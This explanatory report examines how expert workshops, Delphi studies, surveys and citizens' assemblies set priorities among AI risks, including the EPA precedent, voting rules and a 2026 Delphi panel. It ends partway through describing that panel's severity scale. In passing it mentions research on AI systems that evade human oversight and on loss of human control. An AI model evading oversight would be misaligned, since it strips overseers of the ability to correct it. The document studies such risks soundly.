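# How Expert Panels and Public Deliberation Set Priorities Among AI Risks

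## What does it mean to rank the risks of AI, and who is asked to do it?

Ranking the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding which of its possible harms deserve attention or money first. These harms vary widely and include fraud with cloned voices, unfair automated decisions about loans or welfare, cyberattacks, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few companies or governments, and the loss of human control over highly capable systems. No government, company or campaign group can work fully on all of these at once, so many ask others to rank them. Some ask specialists, some ask members of the public, and a few ask both.

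People can rank AI risks by putting them in order, scoring each one, or picking the few that worry them most, and these methods don't always give the same result. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international study, covered 24 risks. The specialists who scored severity ranked overreliance on AI and its unsafe use 20th, but the whole group of experts ranked it eighth when each member picked three top concerns.

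### Likelihood, severity and priority

Likelihood is the probability that a harm happens within a stated period, and severity is how bad the harm is if it does. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Priority is how soon a risk gets attention or money compared with other risks. A large risk may still deserve low priority, for instance because nobody knows how to reduce it.

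Experts can interpret "combination" in different ways. As Ann Bostrom pointed out in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), one expert may look only at the worst possible outcome, while another multiplies the loss from each outcome by its probability and adds the results to get the expected loss. The two can rank the risks differently even if they agree on every figure.

Multiplying works fairly well as long as all the harms are measured in the same unit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official has to compare three AI harms over the coming year.

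| Harm | Chance | Size if it happens | Chance × size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on hospitals | 1% | 1,000 deaths | 10 deaths |
| Fraud with cloned voices | 90% | $500 million lost | $450 million |
| Faulty screening of welfare claims | 50% | 40,000 wrongful refusals | 20,000 refusals |

Nobody can sort the last column as it stands, because deaths, dollars and wrongful refusals are measured in different units. The official first has to assign a dollar value to each death and each refusal. At $10 million per death and $1,000 per refusal, the cyberattack counts for $100 million and the faulty screening for $20 million, so fraud ranks first and screening last. At $50 million per death and $30,000 per refusal, the totals are $500 million and $600 million, so screening ranks first and fraud last, even though the probabilities are unchanged. An official who thinks that a wrongful refusal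 violates a right, and that rights have no price, can use neither set of values and needs another kind of rule, such as a limit that no system may exceed.

Ranking different kinds of harm implies a rate of exchange between them, even if nobody states it. Hammitt (1997), in *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, imagined a list on which losing 100 million acres of wetland is worse than the extinction of one songbird species, which is worse than losing one million acres. Anyone who endorses that list has valued the songbird species at between one million and 100 million acres of wetland, whether or not they meant to.

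Hammitt had a more basic doubt about ranking risks by size. If the aim is to remove as much risk as possible with a fixed budget, people need to rank the available actions. Suppose risk A is larger than risk B, and B is larger than risk C. If a little extra money reduces C the most, then A, then B, the right order for spending is C, A, B. But ranking actions takes far more information: what each remedy costs, how well it works, and what new risks it brings. In practice, people often rank the risks and hope that the big ones are also cheap to reduce.

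A ranking also depends on what counts as one risk. Hammitt noted that air pollution may rank high as a single entry, but if it is split into ozone, soot and carbon monoxide, some of those will rank high and others low. Baruch Fischhoff (1989) made the same point about lead in *Risk*, a guide to disputes over risk for the US National Research Council. Lead in the environment may seem worth worrying about even if lead solder in tuna cans does not. Similarly, disinformation would rank very differently on an AI list that gives it one entry than on a list with separate entries for election fakes, invented news sites and fake reviews.

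### Which part is fact and which part is value

Ranking AI risks involves questions of both fact and value. How likely a cyberattack is and how many people it would kill are questions of fact, even if nobody yet has a good answer. The questions of value include which harms matter most, whose losses count, and how much danger is acceptable in return for a technology's benefits.

Experts have a good claim to decide the factual questions because they know frequencies, causal mechanisms and sources of information that most people lack the time to learn. As Bostrom observed, most people would rather not do a nuclear engineer's or a doctor's job. But engineers don't learn in their training how many wrongful refusals are as bad as a death. According to Hammitt, specialists in risk assessment have little specific expertise in human preferences and values. On questions of value, the people who would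 suffer the harm, or pay to prevent it, have at least as good a claim to decide as experts do, and in a democracy arguably a better one.

In 1983 the National Research Council advised regulators to keep the assessment of risks separate from decisions about managing them. Fischhoff agreed that this helps to stop people from presenting values as facts, but doubted that anyone could ever separate the two completely. In one of Fischhoff's examples, accidental deaths in coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal over the 30 years to the early 1980s, but rose slightly per employee because each miner produced more. A government that needs a certain tonnage has reason to use deaths per ton, and a union leader has reason to use deaths per worker, so choosing a measure involves a value judgement before the expert has calculated anything. An analyst who counts lost years of life instead of deaths has also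 decided, perhaps without noticing, that a child's death matters more than a pensioner's.

Values also affect which facts are known, because somebody has to think a question is worth researching. Fischhoff cites the suggestion that the risks of uranium mining went unstudied because few people cared what happened to the miners.

### What happened when the EPA ranked its problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met nearly all of these difficulties in the 1980s. Its staff ranked environmental problems and compared the ranking with what the public feared and what the agency was working on. They published the results in February 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Morgenstern (1987), who headed the agency's policy analysis office, described the exercise in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*.

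About 75 career managers and specialists compared 31 problems over about nine months. They worked in four groups, one for each type of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare", which included haze and damage to materials. They never combined the four types or said that one mattered more than another. They therefore didn't have to decide how much of one harm was equivalent to another, but they also had no single list. No problem ranked high on all four types or low on all four. Global warming ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for health, while indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, ranked high for health but low for ecosystems and welfare.

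The participants had less data to rely on than they had expected. For hazardous air pollutants, for example, they had reasonable figures on about 30 chemicals and little or nothing on hundreds or even thousands of others. They had to guess whether those 30 were a small part of the danger or whether the agency had studied the worst ones first. Morgenstern called the outcome expert opinion rather than objective, quantitative analysis, though the participants ended up confident in the relative order of the risks.

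When the staff set their order beside opinion polls and the agency's own programmes, the mismatch was plain.

| Problem | Staff's ranking of the risk | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
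| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |

Overall, Morgenstern wrote, the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its staff's estimates of risk. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by the agency's outside Science Advisory Board, drew the same conclusion. It explained that the public took its worries to Congress, which passed laws, often with deadlines, and the EPA spent its budget carrying them out. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also stressed that about a dozen separate statutes left the agency little freedom to shift money towards the larger risks.

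The evidence does not show that money was wasted on popular fears, because the staff estimated only the risk that remained after existing controls. Water pollution from factories and towns looked modest partly because the country had spent heavily on reducing it, and cutting the spending might have brought it back. This defence is weaker for waste sites, where the remaining risk looked low even without a long history of spending. The staff had also agreed not to consider whether anyone could reduce a risk, what that would cost, what benefits came with the risk, or whether people had chosen it or thought it fairly shared. Morgenstern still suspected that money should move towards the neglected problems, because the first steps in any new area tend to be the most cost-effective, but admitted that nobody had done the analysis.

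William Reilly, who ran the EPA from 1989, used the release of the board's review to open a national debate on whether science should set environmental priorities, the EPA Journal (1991) reported. The board's first recommendation was to target the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, which is closer to Hammitt's ranking of actions than to the ranking of problems that had started the argument. Many states and cities then ran their own comparisons, and a good number of them included citizens, businesses and campaigners. Hammitt took this as a sign that the organisers recognised how much a ranking depends on values.

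### Why experts and the public judge risk differently

The public sometimes gets its facts wrong, which is one explanation for the gap. Bostrom's review of the psychology lists several well-established errors. People overestimate the frequency of events that come easily to mind, such as those often in the news. They would also rather eliminate a small risk entirely than greatly reduce a larger one.

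The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a different account in *Perception of risk* (1987), which drew on studies that ask people how risky various activities and technologies seem, and how familiar, controllable, voluntary or potentially catastrophic each one seems. Researchers then look at which of these qualities go with a high risk rating. Slovic grouped the important ones under two headings: dread, which covers hazards that seem catastrophic, uncontrollable or unfairly shared, and the unknown, which covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Experts' ratings stay close to the expected number of deaths per year. Bostrom reports that lay people can also rank hazards roughly correctly by annual deaths when asked to. When asked about "risk", they consider more than the experts do.

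If that is right, part of what looks like public error is a difference in values. Someone can think a danger that a company imposes on its neighbours is worse than an equal danger that people choose for themselves without misjudging the size of either. The EPA's staff had set such considerations aside. Fischhoff adds that citizens may reasonably worry most about a hazard they agree is small, because it sets a precedent, because it will grow if left unchecked, or because something can probably be done about it. Slovic later went further in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), arguing that danger is real but "risk" is a social construct, and that whoever controls its definition controls which solution looks rational. Whoever picks the options, briefing papers or speakers also controls which solution looks rational, an influence known as agenda control.

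This defence of the public has limits. Residents who fear a waste dump because it was forced on their town are expressing a value, but others may fear it because they believe it kills thousands of people a year, which is a factual claim that evidence can refute. A poll that measures only how worried people are doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

Expert judgements of risk can be unreliable too. Bostrom notes that specialists can be overconfident and rely too heavily on thin data, and that university scientists rate the risks of nuclear power higher than scientists who work as business consultants do. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay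 judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) pointed out that only one earlier study had tested accuracy, with a mixed group of 15 experts. The nine studies have serious flaws and do not prove that expertise is worthless, but they do mean that nobody should assume experts judge risk better, especially for the gravest AI risks, where there are no annual death figures to check anyone's judgement against.

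### The methods in outline

The simplest way to consult experts is a workshop or conference, where invited specialists argue and try to agree on a shared list or statement. They can test each other's reasons immediately, though a senior or confident speaker may sway the group. A Delphi study tries to keep the exchange of reasons without that pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see the group's answers and arguments, and may then revise their own answers, usually over several rounds.

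An expert survey reaches more people because specialists each answer once, on their own, without discussion. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, 77% of the AI experts agreed that catastrophic risks deserve to be taken seriously, while 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. A scientific assessment panel is slower and more formal. Governments appoint it to summarise the evidence, usually without recommending a policy, so politicians are left to weigh the harms.

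The quickest way to hear from the public is an opinion poll, which puts fixed questions to a sample of the population. Most people answer on the spot, with what they already know. In a wiki-survey, people vote online between two statements at a time and can add their own, so the organisers do not control the whole list. The voters are self-selected unless the organisers recruit a sample.

A deliberative poll starts with an ordinary survey of a random sample. The same people then receive information and discuss the subject, and the pollsters question them again to see how their opinions have changed. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a group of residents by lottery (sortition), usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence, discuss it over several days and write recommendations. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, from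 a non-profit institute that promotes such assemblies, cites a count of 733 lottery-based deliberations between 1986 and October 2023, on subjects from abortion law to urban planning.

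## How do conferences and workshops turn expert discussion into a list of priorities?

To turn expert discussion into a list of priorities, somebody has to pay for the meeting, invite people, draw up a first list of topics, choose a way of scoring or discussing them, and write up the result. Organisers settle much of this before anyone arrives, and their methods differ widely.

Four meetings on AI show how such events vary in topic and participants. In February 2019, University College London (UCL) held a two-day workshop on crimes that AI might make possible, which Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and colleagues described in *AI-enabled future crime* (2020). In April 2025, Singapore's government gathered AI scientists to agree on research priorities, and Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues wrote up the result in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). In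 March 2026, people from Scottish and British public life spent a day in Edinburgh discussing AI policy, which the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes. In July 2026, a coalition of campaign groups, universities and United Nations bodies met in Geneva, and the Global Network Initiative, one of the conveners, published the summary, *Governing AI Together* (2026).

| Meeting | Participants | How they arrived at the list | Result |
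|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, 2019 | 31 | Groups sorted crimes on four criteria | Crimes ranked by threat |
| Singapore, 2025 | More than 100 | Participants commented on a committee's draft | Research areas, in no order |
| Edinburgh, 2026 | 99 | Tables wrote proposals on cards, staff grouped them | 16 recommendations, in no order |
| Geneva, 2026 | 180 | Breakout groups talked, organisers summarised | Recurring themes, in no order |

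Only the UCL workshop ranked risks. Of the other three meetings, Edinburgh's came closest to a ranking, because staff marked proposals that several tables had made and the university later named six of the 16 recommendations as key. Participants in Singapore discussed research topics, those in Edinburgh discussed policy actions, and those in Geneva mostly discussed what governments and companies ought to do. Hammitt argues that people should rank actions rather than risks, but none of these three meetings published the costs and effects that such a ranking needs.

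### Before the meeting

The organisers of a meeting decide what it is about. In Singapore, they limited it to technical research and left out research on AI policy. They wanted people to "embrace AI with confidence" and companies to have room to innovate. The list could not have included laws to limit the power of a few large AI companies, no matter how many participants wanted them.

The choice of participants also affects the priorities. In Geneva, 70 of the 180 participants came from civil society, 39 from standards bodies and foundations, 24 from academia, 19 from governments, 17 from industry and 11 from think tanks. The UN's human rights office helped convene the meeting. Participants asked for bans on some uses of AI, ways to compensate people whom AI harms, and AI that works in more languages. The Singapore meeting included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft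 as well as academics and officials, and it produced a list of tests, safeguards and monitoring methods for researchers to develop. Who attended explains only part of the difference, because the organisers of the two meetings also asked different questions.

The next step is to compile a long list. UCL's organisers collected examples of AI crime from academic papers, news and fiction, which they treated as a guide to current worries, and participants could add their own. In Singapore, a planning committee of eight started from about a dozen earlier research agendas, several of them by AI companies, and the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence for governments. In Edinburgh, each table got a different open-ended prompt instead of a long list, and its members wrote their own proposals after hearing from invited speakers.

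### How UCL's workshop ranked AI crimes

UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime paid for the workshop. The 31 guests were 14 academics, ten people from government, police and defence, and seven from companies. Most worked in Britain, and three came from Poland. The organisers divided the guests into groups of four to six, each with a mix of backgrounds, and asked them to judge crimes that might happen within 15 years.

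Every group rated each crime on four criteria. Harm covered damage to victims and society. Criminal profit meant how far the crime achieved its aim, whether that was making money, causing terror or ruining a reputation. Achievability meant how easily a criminal could commit the crime. Despite the name, crimes scored higher on "defeatability" if they were harder to stop.

For each criterion, the group had a grid of 16 spaces in seven columns, with one space at either end and four in the middle. They wrote the crimes on sticky notes and moved the notes around until they agreed. This technique, called Q-sorting, makes people pick out the extremes, saves them from arguing over the order of middling cases, and prevents them from calling everything severe. But the scores are only relative. The crime in the end column is the worst on the grid, but it could be slightly worse than those in the next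 column or a hundred times worse.

The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the groups' results and put the four criteria on a common scale. They then combined them with this rule:

threat = the smaller of (achievability + defeatability) and (harm + profit)

The first sum represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second represents how much damage it does. Taking the smaller sum prevents a crime from ranking high on likelihood or damage alone. Suppose one crime scores 3 for likelihood and 0 for damage, and another scores 1 for each. The rule gives them 0 and 1, so the second crime ranks higher. If the organisers had added the two sums instead, the first crime would have ranked higher, with 3 against 2.

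Six crimes came out in the top band:

- fake audio and video used to impersonate people, which ranked first overall
- driverless vehicles used as weapons
- phishing messages tailored to each victim
- attacks on systems that AI controls, such as power or traffic
- large-scale blackmail
- fake news written by AI

Forged art and music came last, and AI-assisted stalking was also in the lowest band. The groups thought stalking was harmful, but each case hurts one person, and they gave more weight to crimes that could reach many people at once. This is a value judgement that a charity for victims of stalking might reasonably reject.

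Caldwell and colleagues regarded crimes in the same band as equally worrying and called their weighting of the criteria only broadly indicative. Terror could count both as harm and as criminal profit, which raises terrorist attacks in the ranking. The number of crimes is also unclear, because the paper gives a count of 18 categories but describes 20. UCL's 2020 press announcement still singled out one crime in its headline, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat*.

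Later events have only partly matched the UCL groups' judgments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an update of the Singapore list, reports steep growth in misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual images made without the subject's consent. The UCL groups were right to worry about fakes, but they mainly discussed fraud and the smearing of public figures, and sexual images had no category of their own. They placed AI-driven cyberattacks in the middle band because they were less sure that criminals could carry them out. The 15-year period they considered runs until 2034, so their judgments can't be fully assessed yet.

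UCL's rule ranks a crime higher the harder it is to stop, so the ranking was not a spending plan. The organisers suggested that spending decisions look first at crimes that are very harmful but fairly easy to defeat. Attacks with driverless vehicles are one example, because the barriers that already protect crowds from ordinary cars would also work against them.

### How the counting rule decides the winner

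UCL's choice of formula affected the order of its list, and the choice of formula also affects the results of much simpler votes. Suppose nine experts each rank three risks, A, B and C, from most to least serious.

| Number of experts | Most serious | Second | Least serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If the chair counts only first choices, A wins with four votes to B's three and C's two. But the other five experts think A is the least serious of the three.

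Now suppose the chair gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, a method called the Borda count. A gets 8 points from its four first places. B gets 12, with 6 from its three first places and 6 from its six second places. C gets 7. B wins, though it has fewer first places than A.

The chair could also compare the risks two at a time. Five experts put B above A, and five put C above A, so A loses both comparisons. B beats C by seven to two. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the term for a risk that beats every other one in one-on-one comparisons.

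Participants' opinions are the same in both counts. Counting first choices favors a risk that a committed minority ranks first, while counting points favors one that most people rank fairly high. A meeting that wants a single focus for a campaign might accept A, but one that advises a government on behalf of the whole group has better reason to choose B.

The choice of items for the long list can also change the winner. If the organisers had left C off, its two supporters would have backed B, and B would have beaten A by five first choices to four. An organiser who wanted A to win could get that result by adding C, without changing anyone's opinion of A or B.

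Voters can manipulate a points system by ranking risks dishonestly. Suppose A's four supporters see B as A's main rival and put it last. A still has 8 points, B falls to 8, and C, the risk they consider least serious, rises to 11 and wins. Secret ballots make such tactics harder to plan but don't rule them out. It is safer to publish the individual rankings without names, so that anyone can check whether another rule would give a different winner.

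Some meetings vote on each item separately. At Asilomar in California in 2017, AI researchers and business leaders drew up a set of principles for AI. The organiser, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, compiled a long list of candidate principles from earlier reports, surveyed the guests before they came, and revised the list again after small-group discussions. According to Gizmodo, it kept a principle only if at least 90% of attendees agreed with it. Such a high threshold shows that the chosen principles have broad support, but it selects for agreement rather than importance, because slightly more than a tenth of attendees can remove an item that everyone else considers the most urgent.

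### When the organisers write the list

In Singapore, the planning committee sent its draft to all the participants, who commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The writers aimed to keep the points of broad agreement and did not use a counting rule. They sorted the research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems already in use. The 2025 text does not rank these areas.

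More than 100 people from 13 countries repeated the exercise in May 2026. They added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because prevention had not been enough. They also highlighted research that recent events had made more pressing: on rising misuse, on powerful models that anyone can download and modify, and on systems that evade human oversight. Casper and colleagues reported a high level of agreement on priorities, but acknowledged that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise the research. They did not record the competing rankings or how many people supported each. A government can learn from the document that a broad group of experts thinks all this research is worth doing, but not which part they would fund first if money ran short.

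The Edinburgh event started with participants' own proposals. In each of the three sessions, 13 tables wrote three proposals each on cards, for a total of 117 cards over the day. Staff pinned the cards to a wall, grouped similar ones and marked duplicates to show where agreement was strongest. Each table then had one minute to sum up, and Oliver Escobar, the professor who designed the event, identified the main themes.

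The University of Edinburgh then wrote the 16 recommendations, which it said were its own, shaped by the discussions, and not a verbatim record. Some would benefit the university directly. One is for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI with the university as its institutional partner, and another is for long-term funding of the national supercomputer, which the university hosts. The director of the supercomputing centre was one of the speakers who opened the session on infrastructure, and at least ten of the day's 13 speakers worked for the university. The participants may well have wanted both the assembly and the funding anyway, and people at several tables did call for a permanent assembly. But the university published no count of the cards, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the support was, or whether anyone at the tables suggested the university as the partner.

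The Geneva organisers recorded even less. Four breakout groups met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Global Network Initiative's summary lists the groups' recurring priorities, such as clearer rules for taking part in international talks and more attention to finance, without ranking them or reporting any votes. The Initiative did not explain how it drew up the summary. One of the groups' main complaints was that participants in international AI talks can't see how their contributions affect the outcome.

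### What meetings do well

Meetings can produce a list quickly. According to Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, Singapore's list came out on 8 May 2025, only 12 days after the conference. The committee had prepared the draft in advance, which saved time but also gave its members more influence. Geneva's summary took about six weeks and Edinburgh's no more than about two months. UCL's results took almost 18 months to appear in a journal. New AI models come out every few weeks, so a list that is a year and a half old may already have gaps.

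Meetings also bring together different kinds of knowledge. A computer scientist may know that software can imitate a voice, while a police officer knows whether criminals would use it. On UCL's grids, the two had to agree on where to place the same sticky note. The organisers reported that the guests found the sorting helpful and had enough time to discuss each crime. In the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, Escobar claimed more broadly that people who get time and structure to deliberate produce the grounded thinking governments need. This is plausible, but Escobar designed the event. None of the four meetings' organisers published a comparison with similar experts who answered alone, so there is little evidence that discussion improved participants' judgement.

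The most visible advantage of conferences and workshops is contact with officials, which questionnaires rarely provide. UCL's guests included people from Britain's Home Office and National Crime Agency, who could take the ideas directly back to their work. Singapore's digital minister opened the 2025 conference there. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) noted that some 8,500 people were in the country for a large AI research conference, which made it convenient to bring scientists and officials together. Experts later outlined their three research areas to officials from several governments, as the Ministry of Digital Development and Information reported in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore Government-to-Government Roundtable on Digital Trust*.

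### What goes wrong, and what organisers do about it

Organisers tend to invite people they know. Twelve of the 14 members of Singapore's 2026 steering committee had taken part in 2025, eight of them on the planning committee. One of those eight, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which both Singapore lists drew on. Returning members know the subject and the earlier text, but when the same people write several influential documents, agreement between the documents is weaker evidence than it looks. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that they had worked in English, that their contributors came from only some parts of the world, and that billions of people who don't use AI had no part in the conversation.

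The usual remedy is to recruit by category. UCL balanced its groups among academia, government and industry, and Geneva's organisers published the number of participants from each sector, so readers can at least see who was missing. Singapore's organisers invite comments from outsiders after publication. A few events have also admitted the public. For example, members of a citizens' panel attended the AI Fringe, a series of events around Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, as Davies (2023) reported in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. Even with quotas by sector, organisers choose which academic or campaigner to invite, and that choice can matter more than the quota.

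Some people talk more than others in group discussions. In 2009 the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff published an experiment in which small groups solved mathematics problems. Members with dominant personalities gained more influence and seemed more competent to the others, though they were no better at mathematics. The groups adopted the first answer anyone proposed more than nine times out of ten. Confidence may count for even more when groups rate the harm that future AI crimes will do, because members cannot check those ratings as they could check answers to the mathematics problems. UCL recorded one rating per group on each criterion, so its data cannot show whether a group agreed or gave in to one person.

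Edinburgh tried to prevent this by having people talk in pairs before the whole table spoke, with trained students as facilitators. Staying silent is hard in a pair, and ideas are already in the open before a confident speaker can take over. The university described the technique but did not report testing it. The Chatham House Rule lets officials and company staff speak without their employers reading about it, but it does not stop a dominant speaker, and it prevents readers from learning who pushed for what. A more radical remedy is to drop the meeting and collect answers in anonymous rounds, as the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did.

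Discussion can also distort a group's judgment when everyone speaks equally. If most members already lean one way, talking tends to push them further in that direction, an effect called group polarisation. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni demonstrated it in the 1960s with French secondary-school students. Students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their dislike of Americans also grew with discussion. Members of such a group mostly hear new arguments for the side it already favours, and they may also want to show that they share the group's view. People who attend a workshop because they worry about AI could therefore leave more worried, without having learned anything that would persuade a neutral listener.

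Nobody knows how strongly this affected the four AI meetings, because none of the organisers published what participants thought before and after. The UCL organisers noticed a related problem, the influence of current news. A story about a powerful AI text generator broke during their workshop and strengthened the groups' belief that AI-written fake news was achievable. The organisers also thought that worries about election interference and disinformation, prominent at the time, had influenced the rankings. Working in separate groups helped, because one group's enthusiasm could not spread to the others and the range of scores shows where they disagreed. But separate groups could not correct for a worry that everyone already had when they arrived. Asking participants for their private opinions before the meeting, as the Asilomar organisers did, lets readers see any later shift if the organisers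 publish the answers from before and after.

People who need a joint statement can get one by making it vague. RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) presents the views of five researchers at the American research institute on the dangers of AI. One feared a slow decay of institutions, another an extreme concentration of wealth, and a third the return of smallpox as a weapon. All five agreed that independent research would be pivotal. They could all have supported a statement confined to that point, but it would not have helped a government decide which danger to tackle first.

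The wording of a recommendation can soften between the discussion and the final text. In Edinburgh, some participants doubted that companies should have any access to Scottish patients' health data. In its announcement, the university reported a call for a "statutory" public benefit requirement, meaning one set in law. The published recommendation was for "improved mechanisms and guidance" to ensure that commercial access also benefits society and science. Supporters of either a strict law or light guidance could accept that wording, which leaves governments to settle the disagreement.

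Organisers can limit this by reporting what the participants failed to settle. The University of Edinburgh did so on company access to health data and on whether Britain needs its own AI infrastructure. Organisers can also put specific proposals to a vote and publish the level of support for each, including those that fail. UCL came closest to this by publishing scores for every crime on all four criteria and a measure of how far the groups differed. Readers can see that fake audio and video ranked first, and can recalculate the order if they disagree with how the organisers combined the scores.

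## How does a Delphi study rank AI risks, and what did the largest one find?

In a Delphi study, experts score AI risks anonymously in rounds, and they see each other's answers and reasons before the last round. The study then ranks the risks by their average scores from that round.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is the largest Delphi study of AI risks. From September to November 2025, a team led by Alexander Saeri of MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks. The panel thought that 18 of them each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are. How seriously to take that finding depends on how well the method works, who was on the panel, and what the team counted as a catastrophe.

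### Why experts answer alone, and more than once

RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get better forecasts from experts than ordinary meetings produced. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four defining features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a final average. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous professor, and for the professor to change their mind without embarrassment. Between rounds, the organisers share the whole panel's answers, so quiet members are heard as much as loud ones. After the last round, they take the mean or median of its answers, and nobody has to sign a joint text.

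Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI-written malware will shut down a national power grid within five years, and they answer 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 10%. If the organisers send back only the median, the expert who said 60% will feel some pressure to lower their estimate. But that expert may have investigated a near miss that the others have never heard of. If the organisers also send back the experts' reasons, the other four may raise their estimates instead.

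In a classical Delphi study, the first round is an open question, and the panel's replies determine which issues go on the list. In later rounds, anyone whose estimate falls in the top or bottom quarter may have to explain it. The organisers stop when the answers change little between rounds, even if people still disagree. Rowe and Wright think three rounds of fixed questions are usually enough, because some experts drop out after each one. They also warn against holding extra rounds to try to force a consensus.

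Organisers keep a good deal of influence because they word the questions and summarise the replies. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), a proposal for using AI in Delphi studies, says that seeking consensus can obscure the conditions and caveats experts attach to their answers.

### Does Delphi beat meetings and simple averages?

Delphi panels usually do better than simple averages or ordinary group discussion, though often not by much. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), by Gene Rowe and George Wright, collected the experiments. In 12 studies, Delphi panels did better than a simple average of judgments from people who had not interacted, while they did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, they did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two.

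The evidence is weaker than the tallies suggest. In their 2001 chapter, Rowe and Wright explain that only five of the 12 studies favoring Delphi over simple averages found a significant increase in accuracy, and two of those five may use the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin too small to be significant, or only under some conditions. In one of these, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field but less accurate on others.

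An experiment that Rowe and Wright published in 1996 suggests why reasons matter. Before answering the questions again, some people saw the group's averages, some saw the others' reasons but no averages, and some saw neither. Those who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the right answer. The people who were most accurate at the start changed their answers least, so the group's average moved towards theirs.

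Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, found a smaller advantage for Delphi. They divided 227 students into 44 small groups, 11 of which used Delphi, and asked ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall, Delphi was not significantly more accurate than face-to-face meetings, though it did better on two questions and no worse on the other eight. It was more accurate than the simple average of separate estimates. The students preferred talking in person, which could matter to an agency that needs its experts to support the result.

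Most of this research used students and questions that have a known answer, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Rowe and Wright suspect that it underestimates how well Delphi works, because people who know little about a subject have few reasons worth exchanging. It also provides little evidence about the kind of question that matters most for AI. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, reports that Delphi is usually more accurate for known quantities and near-term forecasts, and that there seems to be only one study of its long-term accuracy. And no experiment can show that a panel was right to consider a rigged election worse than a billion-dollar theft, because there is no correct answer to compare its judgment with.

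### How the MIT and Queensland team ran its study

Saeri's team took its 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. The experts worked from this fixed list instead of naming issues in an open first round. Peter Slattery, who led the work on the repository, was also on the study's core team, so some of the same people chose the categories and ran the survey.

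To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team recruited people through its own database, referrals from participants, professional networks, and a public form where anyone could nominate themselves. It could track responses only for the database and referrals, through which it invited 826 people, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The full panel of 272 came from 37 countries, and 214 members (79%) completed all three rounds.

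Members rated a risk only if they said they knew the subject, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Even 34 is more than the five to 20 experts Rowe and Wright recommend for a Delphi study. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), a smaller exercise of the same type, only seven experts answered every question, and the organisers had to discard answers from two experts who had misunderstood the questions. However, a bigger panel isn't necessarily more accurate, since experiments with panels of three to 11 people found no clear difference in accuracy.

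For each risk, members divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The scale described ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor irregularities at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
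| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

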